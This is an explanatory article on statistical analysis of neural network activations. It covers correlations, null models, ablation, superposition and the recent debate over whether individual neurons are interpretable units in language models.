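# Statistical analysis of internal activations in neural networks

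## What is recorded and how it becomes a data table

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Each calculation produces a number, and anyone who has a copy of the network can save those numbers while it runs. The statistical analysis of internal activations studies these recordings with ordinary data analysis tools such as averages, correlations, principal components, clustering, and regression. Researchers use it to find out what information a network carries at each stage between input and output, and in what form. The main hazard is that a large table of numbers nearly always contains some pattern, which may play no part in how the network arrives at its output.

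### From input to output

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (a number set by training), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function called the nonlinearity. The output is the unit's activation for that input.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example. Three units have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit in the next layer has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinearity is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is also 0.666. A neighbouring unit has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is 0. A different input would change the activations but not the weights.

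Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. In GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model that is small by present standards, each vector has 1,024 entries and passes through 24 blocks. Every block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, also called an MLP, and each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

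The attention part moves information between tokens. It has several heads, 16 per block in GPT-2 medium. At each position, a head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then linearly transforms these tokens' vectors, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The feed-forward part treats each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix of weights to get 4,096 sums, applies the nonlinearity to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 1,024 numbers. The 4,096 hidden units between the two matrices are the block's neurons. After the last block, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

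### Where to record

The three obvious places to record are the neurons, the outputs of the attention heads, and the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) reserves the word "neuron" for a value that has just come out of a nonlinearity, and calls any other single value a "unit" or "dimension". This distinction reflects a real difference between the two kinds of value.

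The architecture gives no reason to think that a single residual-stream unit, such as number 300, is sensible to study on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if someone rotated the residual stream, replacing its 1,024 coordinates with 1,024 mixtures of them, and adjusted every weight matrix to match, the network would behave exactly as before. (They set aside layer normalisation, the rescaling step that precedes each part of a block.) Neurons differ because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, so mixing them beforehand changes the result. This gives some reason to hope that a single neuron responds to a single recognisable property of the text, but does not guarantee it.

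A recording of the residual stream after one block, at every position, contains everything the later blocks have to work with. Every attention head and feed-forward layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so the stream is the only channel between components, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Many neurons also share each coordinate of the stream, with 96 neurons per coordinate in GPT-2 medium.

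Large projects tend to record activations in several places. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. It uses three recordings from every layer, which are the attention head outputs, the output of the feed-forward part and the residual stream after the feed-forward part. None of these is the layer of neurons inside the feed-forward part.

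### The activation matrix

Recording at any point in the network produces a table called the activation matrix. It has one row per token and one column per recorded unit, and each cell holds that unit's activation on that token. For a network that classifies images, a row may represent a whole image. In the convolutional networks common in vision, one filter produces a map of values across the image, so the analyst must either reduce the map to one number or give each location its own row.

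These tables get big. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran replications of GPT-2 medium over 100 million tokens and used every neuron. With 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, the table has 98,304 columns and about 9.8 trillion cells, which at four bytes each comes to 39 terabytes for one network. (They put the storage for two networks at 36 petabytes. The arithmetic gives about 79 terabytes, so the printed figure looks like a slip.)

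The mean of a column is its average over the rows. The variance is the average squared difference from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two columns is the average, over rows, of the product of their differences from their means. It is positive when the two columns tend to be high together and low together. Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1.

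Take two neurons, A and B, on four tokens:

| Token | A | B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both means are 2. The products of the deviations from the means add up to 12, so the covariance is 12/4 = 3. The variance of A is 16/4 = 4 and that of B is 10/4 = 2.5, so the standard deviations are 2 and about 1.58. The correlation is 3 / (2 × 1.58), or about 0.95.

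Centring a column means subtracting its mean, as in the fourth and fifth columns of the example. Standardising also divides by the standard deviation, so the covariance of two standardised columns is their correlation. Standardising prevents a few units with very large values from dominating the analysis, as they can when the data are only centred. But it also gives a unit that hardly varies as much weight as one that varies a great deal, and may therefore magnify variation that is unimportant to the network.

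Nobody has to store 39 terabytes to get these numbers. Gurnee and colleagues rewrite the correlation so that it depends only on running totals: the number of tokens, the sum of each column, the sum of its squares, and the sum of the products of each pair. For A and B the column sums are 8 and 8, the sums of squares 32 and 26, and the sum of products 28. The correlation is then

(28 − 4 × 2 × 2) / (√(32 − 4 × 2²) × √(26 − 4 × 2²)) = 12 / (4 × 3.16) = 0.95,

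the same as before. The program runs a batch of text through both networks, updates the totals and throws the activations away. To correlate every neuron of one network with every neuron of another, it needs four vectors of length 98,304 and one square matrix of products. That matrix has about 9.7 billion entries, or 39 gigabytes, and it stays that size however much text goes through.

However, researchers must decide which totals to keep before the run, and answering a question that comes up later requires another run. Some projects store a great deal of data instead. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it stored about 110 petabytes to produce that release.

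### Choices that shape the table

Several decisions come before any analysis, and they can matter more than the choice of method.

The choice of text affects what the table shows. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active only in medical writing. In a recording without medical text, its column would be nearly constant, and an analyst might well conclude that the neuron is inactive. Their networks had learned from web pages, while the recordings used the Pile, a mixed collection that includes medical abstracts. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues switched from pretraining-style text to conversations, with prompts from real users and replies from the model itself. Recording more text does not fully make up for a poor choice of text, and the rows are not independent samples, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

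McDougall and colleagues report that the size of activation vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and recording sites. They bring the sites onto a common scale by dividing all the activations from each site by a fixed number for that site. Unlike standardising, this preserves the relative differences between columns within a site.

Analysts also have to decide which token positions to keep. Gurnee and colleagues left out padding, the marker at the beginning of a text, and line breaks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this choice can greatly change the results. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 97% of the variance in the residual stream lay along a single direction, meaning one fixed weighted combination of units. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position of each text, the figure dropped to 3%.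 The same exclusion does not work for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, from Alibaba, the share was still 99.7% afterward.

Researchers studying neurons must also choose whether to record before or after the nonlinearity. GPT-2 uses the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. An input of 3 comes out almost unchanged, −1 becomes about −0.16, and −5 becomes practically zero. Values recorded before the nonlinearity therefore preserve the difference between a neuron that was almost active and one that was far from active, while values recorded after it are what the rest of the network receives. Gurnee and colleagues used the values before the nonlinearity to describe the shape of each neuron's distribution and the values after it to compute correlations.

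### Null models and ablation

A correlation of 0.95 between two neurons is weak evidence of a relationship when it is computed from only four tokens. Two columns of four independent draws from a normal distribution would have a correlation of 0.95 or more about one time in forty. A search through all 98,304 neurons of a network for partners to neuron A on those four tokens would therefore find some 2,500 by chance.

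A null model is data, or a network, built to lack the effect in question. The analyst runs the same method on it to see what result it gives when the effect is absent. Shuffling the values in one column gives a simple null model for correlation. A network with random weights can serve as a null model for claims about what training has produced.

With 100 million tokens, chance correlations like those in the four-token example almost disappear, but a high correlation can still be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a neuron in one network had a counterpart in another network trained from different random starting weights. A high correlation between two neurons might only reflect that both layers respond to the same broad properties of text, in which case almost any combination of neurons would also correlate highly. As a null model, they therefore correlated each neuron with random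 mixtures of all the neurons in a layer, and counted only the amount by which the best single neuron's correlation exceeded the best mixture's. This comparison keeps the text and the layer the same and removes only the identity of the individual neurons, which is what they were testing.

Even when a null model shows that a regularity is real, the network may not use it. Researchers test for use by ablation: they remove a unit or a direction, or fix it at some value, and see how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classifying network in which setting a single "snow" unit to zero lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Ablations also need a comparison, because damage to almost any part of a network may have some effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on a smaller model, zeroed the neurons that had counterparts in other networks and, separately, a control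 set that did not.

### Compared with recordings from brains

Many of these methods come from neuroscience, where researchers have long used similar tables, with neurons as columns and moments or trials as rows. Those tables are far harder to fill than tables of neural network activations. One of the most extensive efforts so far, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), pooled recordings from 12 laboratories, which inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice. Software that sorts electrical spikes by their likely source found 621,733 units, some of which combined several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or about 108 per probe. Most recordings used two probes at once, so a typical session gives about 200 columns of well-isolated neurons. The average session has 645 trials. Different mice have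 different trials, so their columns share no rows. The equipment is improving, and *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports recording from 3,072 channels at a time.

With GPT-2 medium, all 98,304 columns are complete for every row. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists further advantages. There is no recording noise, and researchers who forgot to measure something can go back to exactly the same neurons. Anyone else with a copy of the network can study those neurons too, whereas neuroscientists soon lose access to the cells they have recorded. Gurnee and colleagues call networks "(mostly) deterministic". The qualifier is fair because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and round the last digits differently. Interventions are also much easier, since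 researchers can change an artificial neuron by overwriting a number, while neuroscientists need techniques such as optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on and off.

Even complete data do not establish what the recorded activity means. Meshulam and colleagues found activity related to an upcoming movement almost everywhere in the mouse brain, but they also note earlier experiments in which silencing a region that seemed to be involved in a decision made little difference to behaviour. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that there is little empirical evidence that the standard tools are good at quickly finding what neuroscientists are looking for, and proposes testing them on artificial networks.

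## The activity of a single neuron

The simplest way to analyse an activation matrix is one column at a time, where each column holds one neuron's values. A histogram of these values shows how many tokens fall into each narrow range. Analysts can use its shape to distinguish some kinds of neuron from others, but not to determine what a neuron responds to. To learn that, researchers read the texts on which the neuron is most active, and in late 2026 they were debating how useful those readings are.

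### The shape of the histogram

Three numbers summarise most of a histogram. The firing rate is the share of tokens on which the value is above zero. Skew measures how lopsided the histogram is, and kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values. To compute skew and kurtosis, the analyst standardises each value x, using the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and averages the third or fourth power of the result:

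skew = average of ((x − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is symmetric about its mean, so its skew is 0. Its kurtosis is 3.

Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on one token in a hundred and 0 on all the others. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is just under 1, so each active token lies about ten standard deviations above the mean. The skew is 9.8 and the kurtosis is 98. If the neuron's values were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, they would be above zero on 54% of tokens and would practically never reach 10.

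Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for two GPT-2 networks and a third small model, using the values before the nonlinearity. Neurons with a close match in other, separately trained networks had very high skew and kurtosis. Their values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The remaining neurons usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a bell curve.

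These values were measured before the nonlinearity, which can change both skew and kurtosis. Passing normally distributed activations with mean zero through a ReLU raises their skew to 1.6 and their kurtosis to 5.4 without making the neuron more selective. Pooling neurons can also mislead. For GPT-2, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a kurtosis of 3.7 on film reviews and 3.9 on encyclopaedia entries, with almost no skew. But it gives only one figure for each dataset, so any neurons with opposite skews would cancel out.

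Some neurons have a firing rate of zero. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) studies OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and records only whether each neuron was active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a large, varied collection of text. Many of the other neurons in the early layers responded to particular tokens or short token sequences.

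High kurtosis does not show that a neuron has a single meaning. If the neuron in the example fired on two unrelated subjects, each making up half a percent of the tokens, its histogram would be the same.

### Reading the strongest examples

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run the network on a large body of text, collect the few passages on which the neuron had its highest values, and look for what those passages have in common. A language model can do this last step. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from its strongest examples. It then used only that description to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron fired on them. The neuron had fired on 10 and not on the other 10, so guessing would get half right on average.

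Reading only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly ignores most of its range. A neuron that fires on 1% of 100 million tokens is active a million times, so a researcher who reads the top 20 passages sees one activation in 50,000, all from the extreme end. A description based on those passages may not fit moderate activations at all. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* takes ten texts each from the bottom, middle and top of a neuron's range for a given concept, and has a language model examine all three sets.

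A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In one dataset, these sentences suggested that the neuron had to do with song titles. The top sentences among 58,645 from Wikipedia, taken from a question-answering dataset, had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. Each set looked coherent, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the result. The paper presents evidence that the illusion is general in BERT and that others can reproduce it.

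### Polysemanticity and superposition

Even within a single dataset, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly often have no obvious common theme. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated inputs is called polysemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

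The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can fit three features, A, B and C, into them by placing the features 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's value by the corresponding entry of that feature's direction and adding up the products. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU then turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers all three features correctly.

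Features interfere with each other when they are present together. If B and C are both present, the units hold (−1, 0), and B and C each read 0.5 instead of 1. This interference causes little error on average as long as the features are rare. The first unit takes a nonzero value for all three features, so an analyst looking at it alone would call it polysemantic. With thousands of units, the number of nearly perpendicular directions is enormous.

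*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that polysemanticity is an observation and that superposition is only one possible cause of it. Suppose two features lie along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) in the activations of two units. The directions are perpendicular, so the two units can represent both features without superposition, but each unit still responds to both.

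If superposition is the right explanation, studying neurons one by one is a poor strategy. Each neuron would respond to a nearly arbitrary mix of features, and the analyst would first have to recover the hidden directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder. Early results with neurons were also discouraging. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's project on automated descriptions of neurons, recalls two from 2023. In a small one-layer model studied at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Learned features scored better in automated tests, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives these scores as the main reason the field moved away from neurons.

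### The case for neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. The Goodfire study, which Cammarata co-authored, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each block of the model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert runs on every token.

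Unlike GPT-2's neurons, each of its neurons computes two weighted sums. It passes one, the gate, through a smooth nonlinearity and multiplies the result by the other sum. If the gate sum is 2 and the other sum is −3, the nonlinearity turns the 2 into about 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × −3, or about −5.3. The activation can therefore be large and positive or large and negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately as the neuron's two "poles".

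The study's first experiment removed the weakest 92.2% of MoE neuron activations in each forward pass. Loss, a measure of how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in a LessWrong reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the model kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts on each token, and the shared expert stayed intact. Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their range and below the 3rd. This partly answers the complaint that top examples ignore the middle of the range, since the model seems to depend little on the middle. It does not show whether the strong activations have a simple meaning.

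To investigate what a neuron means, Tigges and colleagues looked mainly at what it does in the network and only secondarily at how similar the texts were. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later neurons used it, and called this small circuit a subcircuit. They then clustered a neuron's subcircuits into "modes", each representing one computational function. A mode may therefore include texts that look unrelated, and similar texts may belong to different modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a minor second mode, rarely active, for tornadoes.

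Counts like these need a null model, because a clustering method might find only a few modes in any direction, including a random mixture of neurons. The result would then not be specific to neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, but the percentages in their abstract are for neurons alone and do not show how much better neurons do than random directions.

The study then had AI agents experiment on a neuron and write a description of it. Using only that description, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because even a rough description of a Colorado neuron separates passages about Colorado from random ones. It also gives little evidence of how well the description would work on ordinary text, where most neurons are inactive. If a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and the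 judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the neuron will fire in only about 16% of the passages the judge picks.

Two further tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing the neuron causes damage, and replacing its real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the damage that the best such replacement could undo. In the other, models wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions merely reflected a quirk of the collection.

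Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They address three objections to studying neurons: a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the way a network represents a concept can change between layers, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They examine what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool for estimating how a vector affects the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

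One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many neurons could still fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another does not count toward this figure. On the other two objections, they found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the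 fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. Detection was generally better than with a keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than with classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering worked about as well as it did with trained methods.

### A working hypothesis about whole networks

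Cammarata goes further than either study in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he labels a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misread its original evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

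Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron adds cases related to those it already covers. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated features with the same neuron, whereas under Cammarata's hypothesis it should use broader categories. He trained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second pattern, with one neuron for many kinds of car in small versions and separate neurons for specific cars in large ones. He also reports that improving the architecture, without changing the training data or model size, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the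 last layer easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had previously found almost none in that layer that were easy to interpret.

This is better evidence than a reinterpretation of old examples, because the result could have been the opposite. Reinterpretations are harder to assess, because a determined reader can find a link between many pairs of things. For example, InceptionV1 has a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape that they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. It would help to show raters random pairs of topics, taken from different neurons, and count how often they find a link.

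The *Media Monitor* summary also gives the reactions of three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the big picture.

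In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a possible middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The last point fits with the stream having far fewer coordinates than there are neurons writing to it. She adds that a Goodfire method for splitting up a network's weights found fewer active components in the feed-forward parts than there are neurons.

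### What remains in dispute

The 92.2% figure comes from one model and leaves out the shared expert. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. When all the neurons were ranked together, keeping 12% was enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, but that share is still about 1.5 times the 7.8% kept in the original experiment.

inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose in all four families of ordinary, non-MoE models:

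| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if every neuron had a clear description, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. The router may also be part of the reason expert neurons look so selective. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two other MoE models with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet reported this check for the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

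The choice of dataset also remains a concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and argues that an explanation should hold on unfamiliar inputs, such as gibberish, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safeguards. These tests matter because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

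Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, treat polysemanticity as widespread in language models. Most of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined in GPT-2 had no counterpart in other networks, and these were the ones with bell-shaped histograms. This fits poorly with the view that neurons are natural units, but does not refute it. Two networks could divide the same subject differently, one with a single neuron for cars and the other with a neuron for each kind of car. A neuron with a bell-shaped histogram could also have a clear meaning in the top few percent of its range, where the Goodfire study found most of the influence.

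In the description test from *Sparse Transformer*, neurons from a network that keeps only its strongest activations scored 0.866. This was 43% higher than the score for an ordinary network with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary network scored about 0.61, not far above guessing. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components do.

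Evidence from language models is more favorable to neurons as units of analysis. Transcoders are small networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using learned features, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that many of those features are effectively single neurons. The rest vary between training runs, but they include many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues in which neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement were about as small and as faithful to the model as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

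Cammarata regards the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes 18 "Lion King" neurons in Qwen3-32B. Removing them changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. The group affects the answer, but the experiment does not show whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether a different group could have the same effect. In smaller models, replacing the activations of 12 neurons produced similar changes on most of the two-step questions tested, but the same neurons had much smaller effects on other questions.

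## Correlations between neurons

Correlations between neurons' activations within one network identify groups of neurons that fire together. Correlations between two separately trained networks show whether both learned the same neuron, which bears on the dispute over whether neurons are natural units or accidents of a single training run.

### Groups that fire together

The correlation matrix of a network has one row and one column per neuron, and each entry is the Pearson correlation between two neurons over the same tokens. A single layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons and therefore about 8.4 million different pairs. These are far too many to read, so researchers cluster the neurons into groups.

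Hierarchical clustering turns each correlation ρ into a distance. With 1 − |ρ|, for example, two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 are 0.1 apart, and two uncorrelated neurons are 1 apart. The algorithm starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The analyst chooses where to stop. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) applies this method to neurons that affect how a model predicts rare tokens. K-means clustering fixes the number of groups in advance. It assigns each neuron to the group with the most similar average activity, recomputes the averages and repeats. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) uses k-means to split an ordinary feed-forward layer into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, placing neurons that are often active together in the same expert.

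Both methods put each neuron in only one group, though a neuron may have different partners in different contexts. Factorisation avoids this restriction by describing the activation matrix as a sum of overlapping patterns. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a version from brain imaging that makes the patterns as statistically independent as possible. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses another version and finds that groups for related concepts share neurons. A second round of factorisation merged specific groups into broader ones, such as one for dining and one for music.

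Neurons that are active nearly all the time can distort a grouping based on how often neurons fire together. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) reports that most neurons are among the most active on only about 7% of tokens, while a few are among the most active on almost all tokens. Two unrelated neurons that each fire on 90% of tokens will both fire on 81% by chance. Two neurons that each fire on 1% of tokens, always together, will both fire on only 1%. Counting how often each pair fires together would therefore rank the unrelated pair far above the related one. If each neuron is treated as either on or off, the correlation is 0 for the unrelated pair and 1 for the related one.

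### What the groups have in common

Neurons with similar functions tend to correlate, but often only weakly. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) measured correlations between feed-forward neurons selected for responding to particular semantic roles, such as the person who does something or the thing it is done to. The average was about 0.24 between neurons for the same role and 0.10 between neurons for different roles. Some difference is expected, because neurons selected for the same role tend to be active on the same sentences.

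*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the sets of neurons that different tasks engage and finds that the tasks form four clusters that match cognitive domains. Tasks in the same domain also have similarly worded prompts, which could produce the same clusters. The researchers therefore tried to recover the clusters from four measures of prompt similarity, and report that this similarity does not explain the result.

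The Goodfire study *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* searched for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using 10 million prompts. For each prompt, the researchers listed the five neurons in each layer with the most influence on the predicted next token. They estimated influence by multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if the activation changed slightly. They linked two neurons if they appeared together far more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and clustered the resulting network.

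The researchers tested each group of neurons on new prompts. To pass, a group had to change the prediction when removed and preserve it when kept without nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts. A language model then classified a large sample of the groups and labeled 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% as suppressing a particular word. Only 2.9% were labeled as dealing with grammar, but these account for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified groups explain. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six has almost no effect because the other five compensate.

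These results depended on the gradients. In a smaller comparison, the researchers chose neurons by activation alone, in three different ways. These groups passed the tests on 2.5 to 2.7% of prompts, no better than the 2.9% for groups with shuffled members. Groups built with the main method passed on 9.9%. The neurons that are most active together therefore poorly predict which neurons jointly determine the next token. The comparison used only the top five neurons per layer at the last token of each prompt, so full correlation matrices might do better.

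The correlations can also serve as data. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) computed a separate correlation matrix for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, using coordinates of the residual stream rather than feed-forward neurons. They then trained simple models to predict from this matrix how well the language model would do on the text. In three small language models, the predictions explained 85 to 91% of the variance, compared with 39 to 43% for predictions from activations. The comparison is not quite even, because a layer with 768 units has 768 activations but its correlation matrix has nearly 590,000 entries.

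Zheng and colleagues also found that nearly 40 units were among the 50 most strongly connected in every text. Setting the most connected 1% of units in a middle layer to zero cut accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by 45 to 70%, while doing the same to random units lowered it by less than 1%. This shows that the highly connected units matter for accuracy, but not that the model uses the correlations between them.

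### Matching neurons across networks

Random starting weights determine which position in a layer a neuron ends up in. Neuron 300 of one network therefore has no reason to correspond to neuron 300 of another, and researchers have to compare every possible pair. Gurnee and colleagues keep each neuron's highest correlation and subtract the highest one from their null model, in which a random rotation replaces the neurons of each layer with mixtures. The difference, averaged over several comparison networks, is the excess correlation:

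excess correlation = average of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

The subtraction is necessary because the highest of thousands of correlations can be large even when no candidate matches the neuron especially well. Suppose that, because neurons share responses to broad properties of text, one neuron's correlations with 98,304 candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About two thirds of the correlations will be between −0.1 and 0.1, but the highest will be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.44.

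Rotation is a good baseline because a rotated layer offers as many candidates as before and contains the same information, since anyone who knows the rotation can undo it. (The random matrix that Gurnee and colleagues used is only approximately a rotation.)

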